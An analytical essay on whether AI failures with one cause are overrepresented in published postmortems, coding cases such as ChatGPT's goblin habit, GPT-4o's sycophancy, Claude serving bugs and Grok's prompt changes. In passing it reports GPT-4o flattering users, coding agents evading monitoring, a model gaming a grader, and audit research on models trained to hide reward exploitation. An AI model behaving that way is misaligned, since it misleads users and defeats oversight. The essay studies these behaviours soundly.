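# Why neural network failures with single causes may be overrepresented in the record

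## The claim and what it would take to test it

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Neural networks drive chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they sometimes fail in ways their developers did not intend. For example, a chatbot might flatter its users, lose track of a task halfway through, or insert Thai characters into an English answer. After some of these failures, the developer publishes a postmortem, a written account of what failed, why, and what the developer changed. The public record of neural network failures consists of postmortems, research papers, incident databases, press reports and system cards (developers' descriptions of new models and their tests).

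Many of the best-known failures in the record have a single reported cause, such as a reward signal, a faulty update or a compiler bug. Neural networks may mostly fail that way, or failures with one cause may be easier to diagnose, publish and retell, while messier failures go unrecorded or are simplified in the reporting. If the second explanation is right, single-cause failures are overrepresented, meaning that they make up a larger share of the record than of all the failures people notice. This matters for diagnosing a future misaligned model, one that pursues ends its developers did not intend, because past successes at finding causes are the main evidence that such a diagnosis would succeed.

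### How a model comes to behave as it does

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build these systems. They first collect and filter huge amounts of text, images and other data from across the internet. In pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of these examples, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of its connections, whenever the model makes mistakes. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which encodes a broad range of information but which developers have not yet turned into an assistant.

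The shaping happens in post-training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. In supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Separate signals may measure whether a response is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weighting matters as much as the choice of signals, because adding a signal reduces the influence of the others. OpenAI also tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one updated model, which could have problems that none of the separate tests would catch.

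The developer builds a product around the finished model. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user types anything. Serving software sends each request to a server, runs the network on the chips there, and picks each next word from the probabilities the network computes.

A cause can occur at any point in this chain. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults, all in the serving software. Some requests went to the wrong servers, a misconfiguration corrupted the output, and a compiler (software that translates code into instructions for a chip) sometimes produced wrong results when the system looked for the most likely words. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces complaints about the company's coding tool to a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier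 reasoning, and a system prompt line that limited answer length.

A user who gets a worse answer cannot tell which step in the process caused it. Outside researchers often can't tell much more, because the public knows little about how developers build and test most leading models, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

### One cause, several together, or very many

*Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2003) starts from the usual definition of a cause as an earlier event without which the effect would not have occurred. Taken literally, this makes the electricity supply a cause of every software failure. Zeller therefore compares the failing case with the most similar case in which the program works, and calls only the smallest difference between them the actual cause.

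A single-cause failure is one that would not have happened without one identifiable factor and that needed no other unusual factor. In an interaction, two or more factors together produce a failure that none would produce alone. A diffuse cause consists of many influences, such as the documents in a large body of training text, none of which matters much by itself.

Suppose a travel company runs a booking assistant. One morning it quotes every price in yen because an engineer uploaded a settings file with the wrong currency code. This failure has a single cause, since nothing else was wrong and restoring the old file fixes it. A month later, the assistant starts offering flights that have already left. Two updates went out that week. One removed the current date from the system prompt, and the other told the model never to ask customers a clarifying question. With only the first update, the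 assistant would have asked for the date, and with only the second, it would have read the date in the prompt. It guesses the date because the two updates interact. The company also finds that its assistant describes hotels in poorer districts as less safe than similar hotels elsewhere. This failure has a diffuse cause, because thousands of travel reviews in the pretraining data lean slightly that way, and deleting any hundred of them would make no measurable difference.

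The departed flights example shows why the definition of a single-cause failure has a second half. Undoing either update fixes the problem, so each passes the test of "without it, no failure". An investigator who found the missing date first and fixed the problem by restoring it could honestly write a postmortem that names one cause. The investigator would discover the other update only by also asking whether the missing date would have done any harm by itself.

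The argument for overrepresentation depends on three properties that make a cause easy to find. A discrete cause is either present or absent as a whole, like the settings file. A recent cause arrived shortly before the failure appeared. An engineered cause is a change somebody made deliberately, though not for its harmful effect, and such changes tend to have a recorded date, an author and a way to undo them. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes the ideal situation for an investigator, in which a program worked yesterday but fails today, and the search can be limited to the changes between the two versions. In the paper's example, an automated search needed 470 tests to isolate the one change responsible. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a postmortem on its models' increasing use of goblin metaphors, contrasts bugs that "point back to a specific change"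 with a pattern that developed gradually over several model generations.

A failure whose causes are discrete, recent and engineered may still have more than one. The two updates behind the departed flights were both discrete, recent and engineered. A single cause can also be an accident that has been in the code for years. The argument therefore needs two premises. The first, that discrete, recent and engineered causes are easier to find, is close to common sense. The second, that single-cause failures have such causes more often than other failures do, is an empirical claim that could be false.

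### From a failure to a reader's belief

Before a reader comes to believe that a failure had a particular cause, people must notice the failure, diagnose it, publish an account and, usually, retell it elsewhere.

Failures can be hard to notice. The first of the serving faults described in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem began on 5 August and initially affected about 0.8 percent of requests to one model. Users complained, but the company could not tell their complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, as the complaints grew more frequent and persistent. A decline spread over a year would presumably have been even harder to notice.

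Diagnosis depends on investigators' access, tools and time. For example, Anthropic's privacy controls limited its engineers' access to the conversations in which the bugs had appeared.

Developers mostly decide whether a failure gets published. Anthropic said that it does not typically share so much technical detail, but that the scope and complexity of these bugs justified an exception. This counts against the claim, because complexity helped get this case into the record. Failures are also sometimes published without a diagnosis. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) covers a disclosure in which OpenAI admitted that it had no "satisfying explanation".

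Accounts of a failure get shorter as they are retold. OpenAI began its goblin diagnosis by saying that "many small incentives" shape a model's behaviour, then singled out one of them. Someone who reads only the headline of Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* learns about only that one.

Some failures drop out at each stage before reaching the record. If a failure's chance of dropping out depends on how many causes it had, single-cause failures will be over- or underrepresented in the record, even if every account in it is accurate. This distortion is called a selection effect, and its size depends on how much more likely a single-cause failure is to reach the record than a failure with several causes.

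Antidepressant trials are an example in which the missing cases are known. A company seeking approval for a new drug in the United States must report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not it publishes them. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, used the FDA's files to list 30 trials of four newer antidepressants and looked for each one in the journals. The FDA had judged 15 trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the other 15, six were never published and seven were published with their disappointing results reported openly. The remaining two were published in a joint paper that pooled their data, handled patients who dropped out by a method other than the planned one, and led with a statistically significant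 result. A doctor who read every published trial would have counted 17 successes in 24 trials (71 percent), while the FDA's files show 15 in 30 (50 percent).

The drugs' apparent strength changed less, rising from 0.24 in the agency's files to 0.29 in the journals on a standard scale of effect size. The gap nearly disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the agency had unambiguously approved. Evidence that selection occurs therefore does not show how much it distorts any particular conclusion.

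The six absent trials affected which cases readers of those journals could see, and the pooled paper affected what they learned about two trials that were published. The record of neural network failures could be distorted in both ways, since developers may leave interactions unpublished or publish them with only one of the causes. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first account of why an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's fuller account three days later described several changes that may have caused the problem in combination. Detecting absent cases takes a complete list, like the FDA's. An oversimplified case is easier to catch, because a careful reader can compare the stated cause with the evidence for it.

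### How firmly an account establishes its cause

Postmortems also differ in how much testing supports the cause they name. A cause is only suspected if it fits the timing and the symptoms but nobody has tested it. OpenAI described its fuller GPT-4o account as an "early assessment", so the cause it names belongs in this category.

Zeller argues that a suspected cause can be confirmed only by intervention, which means altering the suspected factor and seeing whether the failure goes away. Anthropic ran such experiments on its coding tool in April 2026, when engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for two models, and the company withdrew a line that limited answer length. Yet Anthropic described that line as harmful "in combination with other prompt changes". Removing a factor can show that the failure depended on it,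 but to learn whether the factor was enough by itself, an investigator has to add it alone to a working system.

A single postmortem can include both confirmed and suspected effects of a bug. In a 2025 postmortem, Anthropic confirmed that a compiler bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the bug on Claude Sonnet 4, but undid the related change there as a precaution.

Causes are much easier to confirm at some stages of the chain than at others. Zeller could assume that a programmer can run a program repeatedly under altered conditions, and a system prompt or a server setting can be tested the same way. Hardly anyone has the resources to repeat months of pretraining to see what a different set of documents would have done. Confirmed causes will therefore tend to come from the stages that are easy to rerun, regardless of where failures actually begin.

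A correct diagnosis can also come too late. OpenAI found the source of its models' goblin habit only after it had begun training GPT-5.5, which turned out to have the habit too. For safety, the most valuable diagnoses come early enough to prevent the harm or keep the fault out of the next model.

### What would refute the claim

The claim is that single-cause failures make up a larger share of the record than of all the failures people noticed. Testing it requires comparing those two shares. A long list of single-cause postmortems is not enough, because the list would exist whether most network failures have a single cause or single-cause failures are mostly the ones that get recorded.

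A proper test needs a cohort, which is a set of failures that someone lists as people notice them, before anyone knows the causes, and then follows to the end. The failures in the cohort and in the record must also be classified by the same definitions. Even then, some failures in the cohort will stay unexplained, and these need not be complicated, since investigators can also fail to find a single bug. If they explained 40 failures out of 100 and found one cause in 30 of those 40, the true share of single-cause failures could be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent. A cohort also omits failures that nobody noticed.

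On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment in its models, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the preceding six months. The six reports are not a cohort, but the scheme could supply one if OpenAI logs every failure when somebody first notices it and discloses how many it never explained.

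## Deciding whether a documented failure had one cause

Before anyone can count single-cause failures, somebody has to decide which failures they are. Two careful readers of the same postmortem can come away with different answers. A coder (in the social-science sense, a person who sorts cases into categories) therefore needs a procedure that other people can repeat:

1. Read the primary account, meaning the latest and fullest one by people who could inspect the system.
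2. List every factor they name, including those they mention only in passing.
3. Ask of each factor whether removing it alone would have prevented the failure. If so, ask whether it would also have caused the failure in an otherwise ordinary system.
4. Write down which tests the investigators ran, and keep these apart from what they inferred.
5. Classify the failure, and separately grade how well the investigators established its cause.

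Whether a failure is recorded as having one cause can depend on which account the coder reads. For the flattery in GPT-4o, a coder who read only *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* would list one factor, while one who read OpenAI's fuller account would list at least three.

The answers in step 3 determine the classification. If one factor passes both halves of the question, the failure had a single cause. If several factors pass only the first half, it was an interaction. If no single removal would have helped, the cause may be diffuse, or the failure may have had a spare cause. For example, if the booking assistant that quoted prices in yen had read the wrong currency code from two settings files, correcting only one of them would have changed nothing. Often the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and the coder should write "undetermined".

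A factor counts as ordinary if it is part of how the developer normally builds and runs its systems, and a single-cause failure may depend on any number of ordinary factors. Missing tests and skipped reviews go on a separate list. Nearly every failure that reaches users got past some check, so counting those lapses as causes would leave hardly any single-cause failures. An update counts as several factors if the developer built or tested its parts separately, even if they shipped together.

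The diagnosis gets one of three grades. The lowest is "suspected", for a cause that nobody has tested. The next is "bundle", for when withdrawing several changes together ended the failure. The highest is "confirmed", for when removing or adding the cause alone changed the behaviour as predicted. The grade depends only on testing, so a coder can be nearly sure of a cause that is graded "suspected".

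### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI first clearly saw its models' habit of mentioning goblins in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, and the company was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked that the check include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

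The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found a clue to its cause. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one option, Nerdy, had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. An average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as an average response without the personality.

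OpenAI then examined answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures.

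This did not explain the other third of the goblin mentions, which appeared in responses without the Nerdy prompt, even though training had applied the Nerdy reward only with that prompt. OpenAI tracked both kinds of response during training and found that creature words became more common in each by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to those without it. Supervised fine-tuning could then reinforce the habit by training the model on its own answers that mentioned goblins. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

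A coder would list four candidate causes for this case: the Nerdy prompt, the Nerdy reward, the transfer, and the reuse of the model's answers. The transfer does not count separately because it is a step by which the reward had its effect. The reuse does not count either, since OpenAI had described fine-tuning on answers from existing models as its normal practice a year earlier, which makes it ordinary by the convention above and leaves the prompt and the reward as the remaining candidates.

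OpenAI in effect tested the prompt's role when it retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often, which means that many of the mentions had depended on the prompt. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI never released with a Nerdy personality, used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had. This rise shows that the habit could grow without users choosing the personality. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's diagnosis, because OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause.

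The reward has had no comparable test. OpenAI removed it but also filtered creature words out of the training data, and reports no retraining run with only the reward removed. Transfer would produce the parallel rise, but so would any other influence that encouraged whimsical writing everywhere. The audit makes such an influence less likely, because the Nerdy reward stood out immediately among the signals. The reward should still be graded "suspected", though the evidence for it is much better than for most suspected causes. To confirm it, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the reward and one without, and compare how often each mentioned goblins.

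An experiment prompted by the goblins gives some reason to doubt that the reward was enough by itself. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on answers that always mentioned a goblin. When every training example came with a persona prompt, the model mentioned goblins in 63.8 percent of its answers under that prompt and in 0.4 percent under other prompts. The habit also stayed mostly confined to the training prompt when that prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When they first trained the model on goblins with no system prompt and then added the persona training, the rate under other prompts rose to 68 percent, compared with 46.4 percent after the first stage alone.

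If ChatGPT behaved like these models, a reward confined to the Nerdy personality would not have spread the habit. Some training outside the personality, perhaps on the reused answers, would have been a second necessary factor. However, Zhao and colleagues taught the habit through examples that all contained a goblin, while OpenAI's models learned it through rewards. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers used rewards to train a small model on coding problems, with a prompt that described an expert programmer and a grader that the model could trick. After training, the model tricked the grader in 49.8 percent of its answers under that prompt and in 41.8 percent with no system prompt. So a habit learned from rewards under one prompt can spread without a separate round of training elsewhere, at least in one small model.

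OpenAI's evidence better supports a single cause for the goblins. However, someone classifying the failure could reasonably attribute it to an interaction between the reward and the reuse of answers, and nothing OpenAI has published would refute that.

### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

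The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought the thumbs data had probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It had also seen memory worsen the effects of flattery in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

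The list of factors includes the thumbs signal, the memory change, the fresher data and whatever OpenAI meant by "among others". It excludes the weakened primary signal, which was a consequence of the changes. The separate list of missed checks is long. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and it released the update even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

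Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether removing any one of these changes would have prevented the failure, and the company's own answer was tentative. The rollback removed all the changes together, so it shows only that the cause was somewhere among them. The release and the rollback show what happened in only two of the eight possible combinations of the three changes, the one with all three and the one with none. The change to the system prompt is even weaker evidence about the cause, because an instruction to stop flattering people could work on a model that had learned to flatter for any reason.

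OpenAI's main argument for an interaction is that each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because OpenAI had no specific release test for flattery and its trials with small groups of users lacked the signals to detect it. The thumbs signal might have caused the flattery by itself and still have passed, so the interaction is as much a suspicion as any single cause would be. Three training runs, each with one of the named changes and a measure of flattery, would do much to settle the question. If none of the three models flattered users, the failure must have needed a combination of changes or a change that OpenAI did not name.

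A coder should record an interaction here, because the fullest account describes one, and should grade the diagnosis as identifying only a bundle of factors. Another coder could defend "undetermined", but a single cause would be harder to defend.

Anthropic learned more from repairing Claude Code, its coding tool, in April 2026. It made the three repairs on different days (7, 10 and 20 April), so each could show something about one change. But two unrelated internal experiments made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce at first, and one of them hid the bug in most sessions.

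### Three faults in Claude's servers

The wave of complaints about Claude in August and September 2025 came from three faults that overlapped in time. Whether a coder records one cause or several depends on whether they are explaining the whole wave or a single fault.

The routing fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature, the ability to read much longer inputs. At first, it affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed work among its servers caused many more requests to be misrouted, reaching 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Some users were affected more than others, because after one request went to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

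The misrouting had a single cause, the routing fault, without which no requests would have been misrouted. The change of 29 August made the problem worse, but a small share of requests would have been misrouted even without it. Most people who noticed a problem, however, did so after 29 August, when complaints jumped. A coder who defines the failure as the 16 percent peak needs both factors to explain it and will record an interaction. To avoid this, coders should write down what the failure was before they look for its causes.

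The case of the corrupted output is simpler. On 25 August, Anthropic put a faulty configuration on some of its servers, and a performance optimisation there occasionally gave high probabilities to words that made no sense in context. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code. The company identified the change and reversed it on 2 September. That change was enough to cause the failure, and reversing it fixed the problem without any other repair.

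The compiler fault affected how Claude picks each next token (a word or part of a word). Claude chooses at random from the more likely candidates, and finding those means sorting numbers spread across many chips. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its system sometimes dropped the most probable token when the randomness was set to zero, and engineers added a workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding. The model computed its probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some of the operations to more precise 32-bit ones, so the two sets of operations could rank different tokens highest.

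In August 2025, the engineers rewrote the code to fix the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault. To save time, the system used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and on these chips the method sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The errors also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on.

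The failure is best classified as having a single cause, the compiler fault, although two other readings are possible. Either removing the compiler fault or keeping the workaround would have prevented the failure, which suggests an interaction. Zeller's comparison with the most similar working system identifies the rewrite as the cause, because the compiler fault was present both before and after it. But the workaround was a patch for another problem and hid this one by luck. A system without a lucky patch is an ordinary system, and in an ordinary system the fault does harm on its own. Coders who regard the patched system as normal will disagree, and the definition does not prove them wrong.

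This fault also shows why each cause needs a separate grade for each model. Anthropic isolated the error in a short program, which gave correct results on conventional processors, and shared the program with the compiler's engineers. A coder should write "confirmed" for Claude Haiku 3.5 but only "suspected" for Sonnet 4, where Anthropic could not reproduce the bug, and for Claude Opus 3, where it had only user reports consistent with the bug.

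Each of the three faults would have made some answers worse by itself, so together they do not count as an interaction. Their overlap mainly made diagnosis harder, because users of different models and platforms reported different symptoms that pointed to no single cause. For counting purposes, they are three failures that happened to coincide. A press summary that treats them as one incident with three causes is not wrong, but it produces a different count.

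### An unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had a failure with one plain cause in May 2025, when it began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, a user who asked about a baseball player's salary got a discussion of that claim and an anti-apartheid song.

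VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement posted on X by xAI, Grok's developer. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and have staff monitor the bot around the clock.

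The change passes both halves of the question in step 3. Without it, Grok would have had no instruction to bring up the topic, and an instruction of this kind could cause the behaviour without any other fault. But the diagnosis is poorly documented. VentureBeat pointed out that xAI did not publish the added wording or explain how it had passed the company's approval process. Platformer reported that the behaviour stopped within a few hours, which fits a reversal of the change, but xAI's statement mentions no test. Under the rules above, the cause is very plausible but only suspected. Grok told users that a rogue employee was responsible, but a coder should ignore that claim because a chatbot's remarks about its own malfunction are more of its output and do not come from an investigation.

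A coder interested in how xAI runs its systems might count the gap in the review process as a second factor. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives this some support. It reports that in February 2025 Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and that an xAI co-founder blamed an unapproved prompt change then too. The new instruction explains why Grok brought up South Africa on 14 May, but a coder asking why people kept altering Grok's prompt without permission would point to the review process.

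A developer can also attribute a second failure to a cause that may explain only the first. Grok later expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, and xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised change, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. But an instruction to give a specific response on one political topic does not obviously explain Grok's answer about the Holocaust. A coder should treat that answer as a separate failure with a weaker diagnosis.

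Grok failed again two months later, and this time xAI described its tests. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the bot produced Nazi references, sometimes without prompting from users. xAI traced the start of the episode to a code update late on 7 July. In a further statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had run several ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each part does. These pointed to three lines in Grok's instructions. One told it not to be afraid of offending people, another to match the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

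This diagnosis rests on more testing than the one from May, but the number of causes is less clear. A coder who stopped at the code update would record a single cause, because undoing the update would have prevented the failure. However, the three lines are separate instructions, and the convention for bundled changes counts them as three factors. xAI did not publish what happened when it removed each line alone, so the case is undetermined. The lines may have interacted, or each may have separately caused similar misbehaviour.

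### How far two coders can differ

Two coders could read the same sources correctly and still disagree about how many failures had a single cause. The first might count each of Anthropic's faults as a separate failure, accept OpenAI's account of the goblins, and treat Grok's July code update as one factor. This coder would find a single cause in six of the seven failures in the table below (86 percent), all except GPT-4o. The second might count the complaints about Claude as one failure with several causes, regard the goblins as an interaction, and count the three lines in Grok's July instructions as separate causes. This coder would find a single cause in only one of five failures (20 percent), the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt.

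The seven failures are illustrations, not a sample, so neither percentage can be generalized to neural networks. Any published count of single-cause failures should include its coding rules, and at least two people should classify each case separately before comparing their answers. The table gives the classifications argued for above.

| Failure | Factors on the list | Test reported | Classification | Grade of diagnosis | Where a careful coder could disagree |
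|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins in ChatGPT, 2025–2026 | Nerdy reward, Nerdy prompt, reuse of the model's answers | Retired the prompt; removed the reward and filtered the data, with no run isolating the reward | Single cause (the reward) | Suspected | Reuse of answers may have been necessary for the spread, which would make it an interaction |
| Flattery in GPT-4o, April 2025 | Thumbs signal, memory, fresher data, other changes | Rolled back the whole update | Interaction | Bundle only | Undetermined, because the separate tests did not measure flattery |
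| Misrouted Claude requests, August–September 2025 | Routing fault, change in how servers shared work | Corrected the routing | Single cause (the routing fault) | Confirmed | Interaction, if the failure is the 16 percent peak |
| Corrupted Claude output, August–September 2025 | Faulty server configuration | Reversed that change | Single cause | Confirmed | Part of one larger incident |
| Lost tokens in Claude, August–September 2025 | Compiler fault, removal of the workaround | Isolated the fault in a short program; could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 | Single cause (the compiler fault) | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Interaction, if the patched system counts as normal |
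| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Unauthorised prompt change | None described | Single cause | Suspected, though very plausible | The gap in the review process as a second factor |
| Grok's Nazi references, July 2025 | Code update, three lines of instructions | Ablations, without separate results for each line | Undetermined | Bundle only | Single cause, if the code update counts as one factor |

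## Why discrete, recent and engineered causes are easier to find

Only three diagnoses in the table above are graded "confirmed" for at least one model, and all three concern the software that serves Claude to its users, not a reward signal or training text. Serving software may break more often, but the tools for finding causes are also much better at finding them in server settings than in training sets.

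### What each tool needs from a cause

The simplest tool is a change log, a dated list of what the developer has altered. The investigator looks for an entry from shortly before the first complaints. This works only if the cause was a change and somebody wrote it down, and even then the right entry may look too ordinary to suspect. Anthropic, for example, did not immediately connect a jump in complaints about Claude with a routine change it had made to its servers the same day.

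A before-and-after comparison runs the same prompts on a version with the fault and a version without it. If the cause is recent and discrete, the previous version can serve as the one without the fault, but if the fault developed over several generations of models, every available version may have some of it. OpenAI avoided this problem in the goblin case by comparing different answers to the same task, which was possible because creature words are easy to search for.

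A rollback restores an earlier version of a model to see whether the failure stops. It can identify the cause only if it undoes a single change. The rollback of GPT-4o undid more than one, so it ended the flattery without showing which change was responsible.

Ablation, the removal of one part at a time, doesn't require knowing a system's history. It can therefore find a cause that is years old, as long as the cause is a part that can be removed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports ablations of Anthropic's recipe for a training dataset meant to stop Claude misbehaving in staged ethical dilemmas. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its draft answers, the trained model misbehaved in 19 percent of tests. The rate was 2 percent without the step in which Claude revised the prompts, which was within the margin of error of the full recipe's rate.

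Data attribution scores training examples by how much each contributed to a behaviour. To use it, an investigator needs the training data, and some examples have to matter much more than the rest. Model diffing compares the activity inside two versions of a model as they process the same text. It works best when the training between the two versions changed the model in one consistent direction.

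The seventh tool is bisection, which searches an ordered list of changes by repeatedly halving it and testing the version at the midpoint. Of the seven, only ablation and data attribution work without a record of changes or a version that lacks the fault, and the other five favour recent causes by design.

### Why bisection names one change

Suppose the travel company's booking assistant has gone through 64 changes since it last worked, and one of them broke it. The engineers test the version after change 32. If it works, the change that broke it is among the last 32, and if it fails, that change is among the first 32. By halving the remaining list with each test, they always find the change in six tests. If any two changes could have caused the failure together, the engineers would have 64 × 63 ÷ 2 = 2,016 possible pairs to consider.

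In the example of the assistant that offered flights that had already left, the failure requires two updates. These could be change 20, which removed the date from the system prompt, and change 50, which added an instruction never to ask a clarifying question.

| Test | Changes included | Date missing? | Questions forbidden? | Result | Suspects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–32 | Yes | No | Works | 33–64 |
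| 2 | 1–48 | Yes | No | Works | 49–64 |
| 3 | 1–56 | Yes | Yes | Fails | 49–56 |
| 4 | 1–52 | Yes | Yes | Fails | 49–52 |
| 5 | 1–50 | Yes | Yes | Fails | 49–50 |
| 6 | 1–49 | Yes | No | Works | 50 |

The engineers conclude that change 50 caused the failure, and the assistant works again when they withdraw it. But the date was missing from every version they tested, so no test could have shown that its absence mattered. When a failure needs two changes, bisection always leads to the later one, because every version before it works. If the company had shipped the two changes in the opposite order, the same search would have led the engineers to the missing date.

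Engineers who don't bisect will also arrive at the last necessary change if they read the change log backwards from the first complaint and stop at the first entry whose removal helps.

The engineers could find the other change without testing all 2,016 pairs. They could first add only change 50 to the original version. The assistant would still work because it would still have the date, so they would know that change 50 was not enough to cause the failure. They could then keep change 50 in place and bisect the 49 changes before it, which takes at most six more tests. The full search would take 13 tests instead of 6. But the product already works after the first search, so nobody urgently needs the other seven tests. Those tests also require change 50 to run without the 49 changes before it, which is easy for a line in a prompt but may be impossible for code that relies on earlier code.

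Bisection identifies a single change even when many changes contributed to the failure. Suppose each of the 64 changes makes the assistant's answers slightly shorter, and the engineers call a version broken if its answers average under 100 words. The search will end at whichever change took the average below 100, though that change shortened the answers no more than the changes around it. Removing that change from the current version would expose the error, because the answers would barely get longer. In the departed-flights case, the same check fixes the problem and leaves the second cause hidden.

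The method also needs a clear result at every step. With Anthropic's compiler fault, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The routing fault initially affected 0.8 percent of requests. At that rate, an engineer would need about 370 independent requests for a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected request. If each of six results is 95 percent reliable, the chance that all six are right is 74 percent.

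### What one test costs

Each step of a bisection needs a working copy of the system as it stood at that point. For a system prompt, that means an edited text file and some test questions.

Preference training is a stage of post-training in which the model learns from pairs of answers, with the better one marked. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) ranked 378,341 of these pairs by their contribution to one flaw. This cost about $30 in computing, while two rival methods cost $320 and $500. But to check a ranking, they had to repeat all of preference training on altered data, which is partly why they investigated only one of the several behaviours they had noticed.

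Pretraining costs far more. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards, and each run took about 20,000 H100 chip-hours. At the $2.50 an hour that Xiao and Aranguri assumed, one run costs $50,000 and a six-step bisection costs $300,000. At the same rate, a commercial run that used 50,000 H100s for two months would cost $180 million, and six such runs would cost more than $1 billion.

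These prices matter most when researchers test how factors interact. Trying all eight combinations of three factors costs almost nothing with prompts, but eight pretraining runs would cost $400,000 even with the small models. Some tests may not need a full run, however. Tice and colleagues changed the data only in the last tenth of base-model training and still got most of the improvement in behaviour that they got from changing it throughout.

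### Finding flaws that researchers planted

Researchers can measure how well such tools work by deliberately planting a flaw in a model, which they then call a model organism, and asking someone who doesn't know what the flaw is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in its reward signal and conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model found the hidden objective.

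Four teams are a small sample, and they can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and had an AI agent audit them. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in four models. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and was then trained not to confess by one of two methods. The agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and one correct guess was enough to succeed.

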